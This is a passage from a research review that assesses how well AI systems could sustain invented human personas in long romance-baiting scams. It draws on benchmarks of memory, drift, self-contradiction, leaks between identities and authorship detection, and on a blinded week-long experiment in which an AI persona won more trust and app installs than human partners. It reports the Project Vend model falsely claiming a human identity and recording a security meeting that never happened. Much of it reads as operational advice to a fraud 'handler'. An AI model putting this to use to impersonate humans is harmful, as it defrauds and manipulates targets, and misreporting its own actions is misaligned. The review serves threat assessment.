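Several researchers argue that a scaffold should keep the original messages and search them, rather than have a model rewrite them first. A rewrite happens before anyone knows what the target will ask, so it might drop a detail that matters later, such as Ruth's name.

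*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) provides the strongest contrast, testing five strategies under identical conditions. On 200 LoCoMo questions, it measured how often the evidence was among the first five items each strategy returned.

| Strategy | Evidence in the first five items | Answer overlap with the key (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over all turns | 57.3% | 0.112 |
| Periodic summaries | 0.5% | 0.046 |
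| Graph of people and things | 0.1% | 0.044 |
| Most recent 16 turns | 0% | 0.045 |
| Recent turns plus web search | 0% | 0.044 |

Recent turns and web results can't supply a fact from months ago. The near-zero result for summaries is more surprising. The measure may partly explain it, because it gives higher scores to methods that rank items by relevance to the question, but the summaries also led to worse answers. Cherif built the graph with basic language-processing software that handles informal chat badly, so a better graph might do much better. He used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the answers and to judge how faithful they were to the evidence. Even with search, the answers were poor. On the two datasets with shorter histories, the gap between search and summaries was much smaller.

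Other results also support this. Threader and Self-RAG both search the original text, and Self-RAG beat four of the five rewriting systems in Cai and colleagues' test. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title after training on one LoCoMo conversation and validating on the other nine.

Wu and colleagues explain that a simple search can miss a single remark about Ruth if the software represents a whole session with one embedding, because the remark has little influence on that embedding. They instead scored each session by its best-matching turn. On LoCoMo, the top three sessions then contained 69% of the evidence, compared with 57% for the best rival method. Their method also involves more than search, since a second model removed irrelevant text before the first one answered.

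These benchmarks may favour search over more elaborate systems. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo questions and 85% of LongMemEval questions need evidence from no more than two sessions. Memora's quarterly questions need evidence from 28 sessions on average, so retrieving a few messages won't answer them. Search can also return both York and Leeds, leaving the model to work out which is current. And it may miss a relevant fact that doesn't resemble the new message, such as the fear of flying in the earlier example.

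Rewriting can especially help with preferences, because someone's tastes may emerge from many small remarks. With GPT-5-nano writing the answers, MemOS got all of LongMemEval's preference questions right and Threader got 63%. With the stronger GPT-5-mini, Threader reached 97%, which suggests that better models can do more to combine such remarks when they answer.

Keeping the original messages seems better for a persona, because a scaffold can always add summaries and a profile to them but can't recover deleted text. Cost is not much of an obstacle to either design. At Cai and colleagues' prices, building memories from three months of conversation with 50 targets would cost about $9 with Mem0 and $44 with A-Mem. Even reading all 50 full histories before every message, about four billion tokens in total, would cost around $600 at the GPT-4o-mini price that Cherif quotes. Stronger models could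 cost many times more, but a profitable fraud could probably still afford them.

### A persona's record of its own lies

No standard benchmark appears to test directly whether a model remembers the lies it has told as a persona. In such a test, the model would invent details about itself, continue the conversation for weeks and then answer questions about those details. HaluMem and Memora concern facts about the user. Cherif replayed fixed conversations and did not test what happens when a memory store contains contradictory facts.

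The nearest substitute is LongMemEval's set of 56 questions about what the assistant said. In Cai and colleagues' test, Mem0 answered 43% of these correctly, about half its score on what the user had said. A persona's scaffold with the same weakness would retain what the target said about their sister better than what the persona said about its own. Mem0 probably has this weakness because it was built for assistants, and a developer could change what the extractor records. Threader and A-Mem both answered 98% correctly, so scaffolds don't have to lose the model's own statements.

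In HaluMem, between 18% and 35% of answers failed because the memory was missing, and another 15% to 30% contained wrong or invented information. A persona that made either error when asked about Ruth would have to explain the mistake.

Even the best score is weak evidence about whether a handler could avoid exposure. A score of 98% on 56 questions means one mistake, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 10%. In the earlier example with 50 personas, the chance of exposure would then range from small to near certain. The handler would probably escape exposure altogether at an error rate of one in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that a scaffold's error rate was below that level, researchers would need it to answer about 6,000 questions without a mistake.

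## Tests of persona drift and self-contradiction

A persona's voice or character can drift even when its memory works. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) distinguishes "remembering" from "being like the same persona". This distinction matters for deception because a target might attribute a change of voice to a bad week, but it is hard to explain why a persona has given two different birth years.

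### How researchers measure drift

Most tests put the same questions to a model at intervals and compare its answers with the first ones. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask about a persona's concerns, emotions and motives before a conversation begins, and repeat the questions as it goes on. They convert each answer into an embedding and calculate

drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ))

where *A*₀ is the first answer, *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* gives the embedding. If the two embeddings point in the same direction, drift is zero.

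Comparing embeddings is a poor way to find contradictions. "My sister lives in York" and "My sister lives in Leeds" probably have very similar embeddings. A persona that cheers up after good news would also score as drifting, although a real person would cheer up too.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating persona drift from self-contradiction. In this study, an AI judge marked simulated conversations of 10 to 60 turns in three ways. The table shows the share of checks that three small models passed in open-ended conversation.

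| What the judge compares | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line with the persona's written description | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Each line with all the persona's earlier lines | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| Answers about the persona, inferred from the chat so far, with the description | 75% | 78% | 79% |

Llama often departed from its description but rarely contradicted its earlier lines. Consistency with earlier lines (the second row) matters most for deception, because the target never sees the description. Llama scored 99.2% on it, which would still mean about 14 contradictory messages among the 1,800 that a persona writes in three months. It did far worse as a patient talking to a therapist, when only 68% of its lines were consistent with earlier ones. Abdulhai and colleagues note that simulated patients tend to recover from depression within a few turns.

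The judge agreed with people on about 94% of the line-by-line comparisons in open-ended conversation, so it can't reliably measure an error rate below 1%. Human raters agreed with one another only about 70% of the time on whether a passage was consistent, which is weak evidence that many targets would overlook a mild inconsistency.

Drift can begin early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That model is long out of date, and conversations between two models have problems of their own. In Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates, models pulled each other's style towards their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

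One model can also start speaking as if it were the other, which Luo and Laban call echoing. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Luo and Laban then relabelled the history given to each model, marking its own messages "self" and the other's "partner". This eliminated echoing and reduced drift by up to 0.04 on their scale. Ordinary chat software already marks which messages the model wrote, so a persona talking to one person probably has most of this protection. Results from two models talking together may therefore overstate the problem for a handler.

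### Invented characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran the test closest to a long deception. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and in the rest asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

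The models kept to their characters less well as both kinds of conversation went on. An AI judge gave them lower marks over time for knowing the character's background, speaking in its style and avoiding remarks such as "as a language model". Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave with no character assigned. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help.

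All of the conversations fit within the models' context windows. The longest ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, about as much text as three months of chat at the pace assumed earlier. The rounds were much longer than chat messages, though, and a persona that writes two casual lines at a time may have fewer chances to slip into an assistant's manner. The characters also appeared in the models' training data, whereas an invented woman from York would not. This could make her harder to sustain, although an ordinary person's voice may be easier to imitate than a vampire's.

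A target who asks for travel plans or an explanation of a tax form may thus do more to expose the persona than one who asks about its childhood. A fraudster who poses as a helpful investment adviser would invite such requests. A handler could repeat the persona's description throughout the conversation, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test this. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of how well simulated customers keep an assigned style, also supplied the persona only once and left repeated steering for later work.

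### When the default assistant drifts

Other research concerns the character that developers train into a model, the polite assistant that disclaims personal tastes. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to this character during real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points, questioned the copy and discarded it, so the questions could not affect the rest of the work. In one example, they asked for the model's favourite programming language. After meaningless filler text, the model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

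An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Ding and colleagues defined drift as the score after filler text minus the score after a real session of the same length. On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations drifted by at least 0.3 points. The drift came early and did not build up steadily. Compaction made little difference, changing drift by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions in 57 sessions.

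A single reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models measured. It included a statement that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences. Repeating the original instructions worked equally well, so the exact wording may not matter much.

The size of the drift is less certain than its pattern. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to all 57 sessions, the average drift was 0.165 points with their main judge, but five different judges disagreed on whether it was above zero. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session that Claude had produced, so some of the shift may have come from imitating Claude. Newer models still differ widely. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

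The subject of the conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, as it played up to 275 roles and as it behaved normally. The difference between the normal average and the role-playing average gave them a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, and they could measure how far along it each reply fell.

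In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, the models stayed close to the assistant persona while coding or editing text. They moved far from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about AI consciousness. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that persona, but only about 10% of the variation in how much it changed from the previous reply. So the drift was mostly a response to the current topic, and a practical question might return the model to the assistant persona at once.

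Drift away from the assistant persona could even help a model pose as an invented human. A persona that loves Python is more convincing as a person than one that disclaims all preferences, and when Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant, its responses began to include claims of a birthplace and years of work experience. Romance-baiting conversations are full of the emotional disclosures that moved these models in that direction. But a model that drifts from the assistant does not necessarily settle into one particular person, and with a stronger push, some models became mystical and theatrical.

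The finding about compaction may not apply to invented personas. Training builds the assistant's character into the model, so a summary can't remove it, whereas an invented person exists only in the text the model reads. If a summary omits her dry humour, the model will lose it unless the software restores her file. The reminder is more promising for a handler because it adds so little text. Adding 78 tokens before each of 1,800 messages comes to about 140,000 tokens, compared with 81 million if the model reread the whole history each time. However, Ding and colleagues tested reminders that return a model to its trained character. A reminder to be somebody else works against that training and might need frequent repetition.

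### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to make Llama 8B more consistent through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely. They rewarded the model for each line that matched its persona's description. Its score on that measure rose by 59% in open-ended conversation, 21% when it played a student and 38% when it played a patient. They report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. They trained and scored the model on the same measure, but people who rated a small number of the new conversations also found them more consistent.

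*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. One receives a full profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the other receives a summary of about 100 tokens and writes the replies. Training moves the second copy's word choices towards those the first would have made. Because the second copy trains on its own conversations, which include its mistakes, it can also learn to recover from them. Xu and colleagues compared this method with others on Qwen2.5-7B, including their own version of multi-turn reinforcement learning. The scores measure agreement with the persona's profile.

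| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues | 82 | 60 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86 | 74 |
| OSPD | 88 | 83 |

The flatter decline is a good sign for persona stability, but 60 turns is at most three days of chat at the assumed pace. All the models also worked from the short summary, but a handler could supply the full profile every time, which would remove much of the problem the method is meant to solve.

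Training a model on a real person's speech can improve its imitation of that person without making the imitation hold up better over time. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three large models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. They used classifiers to check whether each simulated remark sounded like the intended speaker. The share that passed rose from 26–38% before training to 51–61% after. But the gap between the first and last tenths of a simulated meeting was no smaller overall after training, and for one model it grew. The agents could see only the last 1,024 tokens of discussion, which may have contributed to this.

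### Lies under repeated questioning

A suspicious target will ask questions to test a persona's story. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) includes a test in which researchers told models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. About 88% of the most consistent model's deceptive follow-up answers fitted its first lie, compared with 47% and 59% for two other models. Even 88% would be far too low for a handler, though the models are now old and had no written cover story to consult.

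*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much tougher interrogation. Its approach comes from a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who looked for false identities by asking connected questions, checking outside facts and making people repeat their stories. GPT-5 asks ten basic questions about matters such as age, work and family, then 40 more that each build on earlier answers. It also searches the web to check claims about places and institutions, and finally repeats the basic questions.

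A persona might say it teaches full-time at a university, then describe itself as part-time when asked about a particular course. Neither answer is suspicious alone. A target with no special skill could also search the web and might find that the course doesn't exist.

The score for internal consistency combines *C*, the share of questions that the persona properly answers, with *N*, the share of its later answers that contradict nothing it said before:

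consistency = 2*CN* / (*C* + *N*)

A persona that never contradicts itself but dodges half the questions has *C* = 0.5 and *N* = 1, so it scores only 0.67. Penalizing evasion makes sense for a researcher who wants a useful stand-in for a survey respondent. But a deceiver might do better by dodging questions, at least until the target loses patience.

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight systems and put 63 real people through the same interrogation. No system matched the people on a combined measure of internal consistency, accuracy about the world and stability on repeated questions. The three best systems gave the model a written profile or let it retrieve one. The two worst relied on fine-tuning, and one of them came from Abdulhai and colleagues' work on consistency. The comparison somewhat disadvantages fine-tuning, since five of the other systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash,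 a much stronger model than Llama 8B. Still, training that improved consistency in ordinary conversation evidently did not produce a persona that could withstand hard questioning.

Few targets would answer a first message with 50 pointed questions, and a persona could reasonably take offence. The interrogation also took place in one session, with all the earlier answers available. Someone who spread the same questions over three months would seem merely curious, and would also test the memory scaffold.

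### Secrets that nobody wrote down

Language models have another weakness that people do not share. In a guessing game, a model can say that it has thought of an animal without having chosen one, whereas a person who thinks of an animal has chosen it before the first question. The model's next reply depends on the text in its context window, which does not name an animal.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds use the example of a model playing twenty questions. If the player asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the response, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In 2025, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested models with a similar game, asking them to think of a number. The models did not answer as though they had settled on one.

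A written backstory removes most of this problem. If the persona's file records that she left York because her business failed, every later hint can draw on that reason. Without that line, the model might hint at a painful divorce in March and give bankruptcy as the reason in May. The two accounts would not strictly contradict each other, but a close reader might find the story odd. A model that writes private notes before replying can also invent the reason in advance, if the software keeps those notes for later turns.

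The gap matters less in conversation than in a guessing game, because a persona rarely has to commit to a fact before stating it. Once the fact is stated, it is in the chat, and the remaining difficulty is recalling it.

### Lapses of identity and changes of model

Models have occasionally taken on a human identity that nobody gave them. In *Project Vend*, an experiment that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. At the end of March, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next day it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email security. It returned to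 normal after deciding that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and its notes recorded a meeting with security that had never happened.

Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, newer models and better tools made the shop much more successful, but the shopkeeper and an AI manager still sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". These anecdotes come from one business, but they involve the long, unsupervised operation that short tests leave out. A persona that already claims to be human could do similar damage by promising to meet a target at the station.

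An operator can also accidentally change a persona's voice by replacing the model. Ding and colleagues found that drift varied widely even among models from one company, so the persona may behave differently even if the operator moves to the same developer's next model.

Users of AI companions have noticed such changes. In early 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and some mourned it as they might a person. Because the update removed a prominent feature, it is not a clean test of how users react when one model replaces another. A target who believes the correspondent is human would first look for human explanations, such as stress, illness or somebody else using the phone, though suspecting somebody else would damage the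 deception almost as much as learning the truth.

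## Tests of keeping many identities apart

A handler could remember every conversation and keep each persona's voice consistent, yet still fail by letting one persona repeat something a target told a different persona. How easily this happens depends mostly on how the operator arranges the personas' memories.

### Separate memories and shared memories

In the simplest arrangement, each pairing of a persona and a target has its own memory, so the model cannot accidentally repeat a fact from another conversation. Running 50 personas this way mostly means copying the same setup, and each added conversation costs as much as the first and is no harder.

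Commercial systems already keep different users' memories separate. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0 stores everyone's memories in the same database but labels each memory by user, agent, session and application, and a search under one user's label does not return another user's entries.

This works only if the software identifies the right person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test in which a lookup matched two customers. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, AI agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. A handler with two targets called David could make the same mistake, especially if several personas share a messaging account.

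Personas can instead share a pool of memories, so that if one claims to have met another at university, the second can confirm it. But a search that ranks facts only by relevance can return facts that a persona shouldn't know. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study that traced leaks between users to searches of a shared pool.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of one such system. Of 164 searches that should have returned nothing, 72 (44%) leaked information, and 4 of 28 permitted searches missed what they should have found. Nothing leaked between separate groups of agents in 80 probes, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

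### Three personas and two neighbours

Suppose a handler runs three personas: Helen, a new friend; Martin, an investment adviser; and Gail, one of Martin's satisfied clients. The targets, Tom and Susan, are neighbours. Tom tells Helen that he has lost his job and that nobody else knows.

If Martin then offers sympathy, Tom will wonder how he found out, and may realise that Helen and Martin are connected. If Helen mentions the job to Susan, that probably does less damage, because real friends also betray confidences.

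Keeping six separate memories, one for each pairing, prevents both leaks, but a persona can still tell different targets contradictory things. For example, Helen might make up a sister while talking to Tom, and a week later tell Susan that she is an only child. Each conversation is consistent, but Tom and Susan will find the conflict if they compare what she told them. Helen's file would prevent this only if it included her family.

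Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for shared memories that software applies before the model reads anything. The software records who was present when it learned each fact, and admits the fact to a later conversation only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

where *V* is the set of people in the later conversation and *A* is the set who were present originally. Everyone in the later conversation must therefore have been there the first time. Liu designed the rule for an assistant that talks to several people on behalf of one owner, but it fits the example if each persona counts as a person. Tom's lost job and Helen's sister both came up between Helen and Tom, so the rule treats them identically. The deception needs it to treat them differently.

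| Conversation | Does the rule admit the two facts? | Should the model have Tom's lost job? | Should it have Helen's sister? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen and Tom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helen and Susan | No | No | Yes |
| Helen, Tom and Susan | No | No | Yes |
| Martin and Tom | No | No | Only if Martin claims to know Helen well |

Sorting facts into secrets and public claims would not fully solve this, because one message can contain both. If Helen tells Tom, "My sister lost her job too," a record of that sentence preserves Helen's claim about her sister but also reveals Tom's secret, that he lost his job.

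In Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu points out that the rule guarantees this result, so it shows little about how a complete system would perform. The rule also errs towards blocking. It does not identify facts that several people already know, and it withholds summaries that blend facts from different conversations because the software cannot check each fact separately.

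### Revealing facts in the wrong setting

When no rule settles what to reveal, the model has to judge. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each person had about 147 recorded facts, about things such as health, money and relationships. Each also had about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. The model saw all of the person's facts in every task. On average, a task called for about seven of them, and 84 were clearly inappropriate to reveal.

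The researchers measured the share of sensitive facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. A constant 0.1% risk per task would have produced only about 4%, so some tasks were evidently much riskier than others. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share reached 25.1%, because GPT-5 leaked different facts in response to identical requests. A persona sends only one reply to each message, so 9.6% is the closer match for a single target. Several targets who ask similar questions would be more like repeated runs.

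The next table gives results for some of the models over five runs.

| Model | Sensitive facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one case, a model negotiating a lease told the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence. When told to be more careful, GPT-5 leaked less information but also left out more of the necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced leaks with almost no drawback.

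These figures may favour GPT-5, because it was one of the models tested and also decided which facts were appropriate for each task. They also leave out hints that a suspicious target might catch, because the judge counted a leak only if the message stated a fact in full. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because many labels were missing from the published data. Some of those labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out cases where simulated people with different attitudes to privacy disagreed.

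Common sense also helps more in this test than it would help a handler. Most people know that a landlord doesn't need to hear about a suspended licence, but the model can work out that Martin shouldn't know about Tom's job only from a record of who told whom.

Later research finds similar problems in office work. In *CI-Work*, leading models' violation rates ranged from 16% to 51%, and models that completed more of the task often leaked more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training cut the share of sensitive facts that a small Qwen model leaked over 48 CIMemories tasks from about 26% to under 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness can make leaks worse, so an operator who trained a persona to be warm and obliging might make it less discreet.

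### Tracking who knows what

*GateMem* (2026) more closely matches the situation of a handler with shared memory. It simulates an assistant that serves many people in a hospital, office, school or household and must give each person only the information they are entitled to know. GPT-5.4 had the full history of each episode but failed to protect restricted information in 10% of medical tests, 13% of education tests, 17% of household tests and 34% of office tests. The episodes average only about 5,200 tokens, or five days of chat at the pace assumed earlier, so long context is unlikely to explain the failures.

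When the search included information about access rights, GPT-5.4's failure rate in the medical tests fell from 25% to 11%, but the share of legitimate questions it answered properly also fell, from 65% to 37%. A persona with the same problem would keep secrets better but seem forgetful.

Many leaks in the medical tests came from indirect questions. In one example, a patient's relative asks whether a record is the dermatology chart or the one about a sexually transmitted infection, and two of the memory systems confirm one or the other. Tom could similarly ask Martin, "Did Helen tell you my news?"

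*GateMem* uses questions meant to draw out secrets, so the failure rate in ordinary conversation should be far lower. A handler would still need a very low rate. Fifty personas write about 90,000 messages in three months, so one leak per 10,000 messages would mean about nine leaks.

Personas with separate memories could instead coordinate by sending each other messages. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable arrangement in 160 workplace scenarios. Each scenario had three to five AI agents with different private knowledge, who could speak to the whole group or to chosen members. The rate of serious leaks was about 9% for GPT-4o, 8% for GPT-5 and 24% for Llama 4 Maverick, but under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Across all six models tested, 31% of scenarios had at least one such leak.

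The researchers then had each agent keep notes on the other agents' knowledge, goals and beliefs. These notes cut GPT-4o's rate to 3%, while equally detailed notes on its own plans cut it only to 7%. Tracking the other agents' knowledge therefore seems to matter in itself, although GPT-5 barely improved with the same notes.

The agents were also bad at asking for information they needed. In 80% of these failures, the agent asked nobody, rather than asking the wrong person or using the wrong channel. If Tom asks Gail how she met Martin, she may make up an answer without checking what Martin has said.

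A deceiver must also keep track of its targets' false beliefs. *DIAMONDs* (2025) found that models had trouble tracking what each person in a group conversation knew, and did worse when someone held a false belief. Claude 3.5 was among the strong models of that time, so newer ones may do better.

These all test privacy or following a conversation. None has two acquaintances compare what the same persona told them, so the tests don't measure how often Helen would give Tom and Susan conflicting stories.

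### One model behind many voices

Separate memories don't stop personas from resembling each other, because the same model invents and voices them all. For *Synonymix* (2026), researchers had a model write life stories for different invented people. The facts differed, but several stories mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and the "kitchen floor". The repetition persisted with a method meant to draw out less predictable stories. Such repetition can link personas that share no memory, and targets who know each other might notice it.

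Detailed style instructions can make a model's characters easier to tell apart. *Back in Style* measured how well software could distinguish simulated customers by their writing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.48 and GPT-5-mini 0.45 when given only a brief character type. With detailed descriptions of style, they scored 0.59 and 0.64. Characters with conspicuous habits, such as an anxious customer, were the easiest to distinguish. The software still did no better than chance on characters whose descriptions mainly listed features to avoid, such as a busy multitasker.

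*LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that the same model wrote as people with different political views. The articles shared few three-word phrases, but their use of function words such as "the" and "of" was nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. *LLMpedia* treats this similarity as a fingerprint of the model, but two unrelated people writing encyclopedia articles would probably also use these words in similar proportions.

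The model's developer can be easier to identify. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, no result was higher than 35%. Chat messages may be harder to attribute, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) warns that existing attribution methods often do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

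Identifying the model's developer would not link Helen to Martin, since many people use the same models. But a target who learns that a language model wrote Helen's messages has little need to connect her to Martin. In another of Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. The texts in that collection averaged 751 words, about what a persona writes in two days at the assumed pace.

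Human editing removes only part of the likeness between texts written by the same model. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised a model's text to suit their own style. The edited texts varied more than the model's drafts but less than what the participants wrote unaided, and they remained closer to the model's style than to human writing.

No study appears to have measured whether fine-tuning makes one model's personas harder to link. The nearest evidence is Merrill and Srivastava's work on public meetings, in which training made simulated speakers sound more like the intended people. That training used transcripts of real people, which don't exist for an invented persona.

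## A blinded week of conversation between people and an AI persona

Benchmarks can measure how often a model makes a mistake, but not whether a target would notice. Gressel and colleagues came closest to testing that by having people exchange messages for a week with an AI agent they believed was human.

### Two partners, one of them an AI

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university in India and related networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 enrolled in the main experiment and 22 finished it. Those 22 came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, but one of the two was the agent.

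Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. Like the AI, they played invented people, and they had similar instructions and personas. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment in a romance-baiting scam.

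The agent played Jairam, a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai, when it talked to women, and Ananya, a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, when it talked to men. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages and GPT-4o wrote the summaries. Each morning, the software gave Claude the persona's fixed backstory, a plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages, then added new messages as the day went on. The software also timed the replies, kept the persona offline at night and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet.

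This memory scaffold was weaker than it needed to be. A detail from Monday could affect Wednesday's replies only if it was in Monday's summary or among the last 20 messages. At the pace assumed earlier, a week of chat is about 7,000 tokens, and even ten times that would have fit in a 2023 context window.

The agent wrote and sent its own messages, but people had planned the persona's week. The persona fell ill on day 4. On day 5 it recovered and mentioned helping a friend with an app, which set up the request on day 7. To run the persona for three months, an operator would have to write many more such events or let the model invent them, in which case the model would have to remember them.

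### Trust, and ten installations against four

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, giving them average scores of 3.78 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, according to the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The overall score combines several questionnaires. In the table, the effect size is the average difference between the two partners' scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if people trusted both partners equally.

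| What the questions measured | Effect size in favour of the AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection felt during conversations | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.007 |

These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points for the overall difference, so the AI's lead could be trivial or large. Of these measures, reliability is the closest to consistency, since it includes whether the partner would keep a promise. The AI's lead on reliability was smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

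Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) installed the app for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human partner. They call the difference significant but give no p-value. Because everyone received both requests, the test depends on how many people agreed to only one of them. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, six people favoured the AI and none favoured the human. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one person installed only the human partner's app, the split becomes seven to one, and that probability rises to 7%.

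The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked participants to try a productivity app that its persona claimed to have worked on. Some people may have agreed to the AI's request as a favour to a friend. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have looked suspicious. They could have avoided the problem by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

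Many participants described the AI as a good listener, and they typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some of its advantage may come from having more conversation. But a larger body of evidence supports the general finding. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI built more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human. The second of their two studies had 334 participants, according to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*. When the AI shared more "personal" details, people shared more in return, which strengthened the bond.

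A vague persona gives a deceiver fewer lies to keep consistent, but invented personal details help the target feel close to the persona.

### A forgotten name

The agent made obvious memory mistakes. It forgot a participant's name, and it reintroduced itself to someone it had already been talking to. It offered excuses, such as being forgetful that day, and participants readily accepted them. Gressel and colleagues don't explain these errors, but an incomplete daily summary could have caused either.

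A forgotten name is a fairly serious lapse, because it suggests that the persona hasn't been paying attention. Participants let it pass, which supports the earlier assumption that few contradictions lead to exposure. But the researchers did not count the agent's mistakes or how many of them participants noticed, so the experiment doesn't provide a measured rate to replace the assumed 2%. They also describe no case in which a persona contradicted its own story, perhaps because none occurred or because nobody checked. The human partners were playing personas too, so a count of their contradictions would have been a useful comparison.

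The researchers saw too much consistency as a risk. They argue that language models tend to be overly logical, whereas a believable person has quirks, small contradictions and lapses of memory. If they are right, a handler that never forgot anything could seem less human. Even then, its mistakes would have to be the kinds that people make, since someone can plausibly forget a new friend's name but not whether they have a sister.

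Some participants briefly doubted that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One, suspicious because the replies were so kind, asked whether Jairam was using AI. Jairam said that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him.

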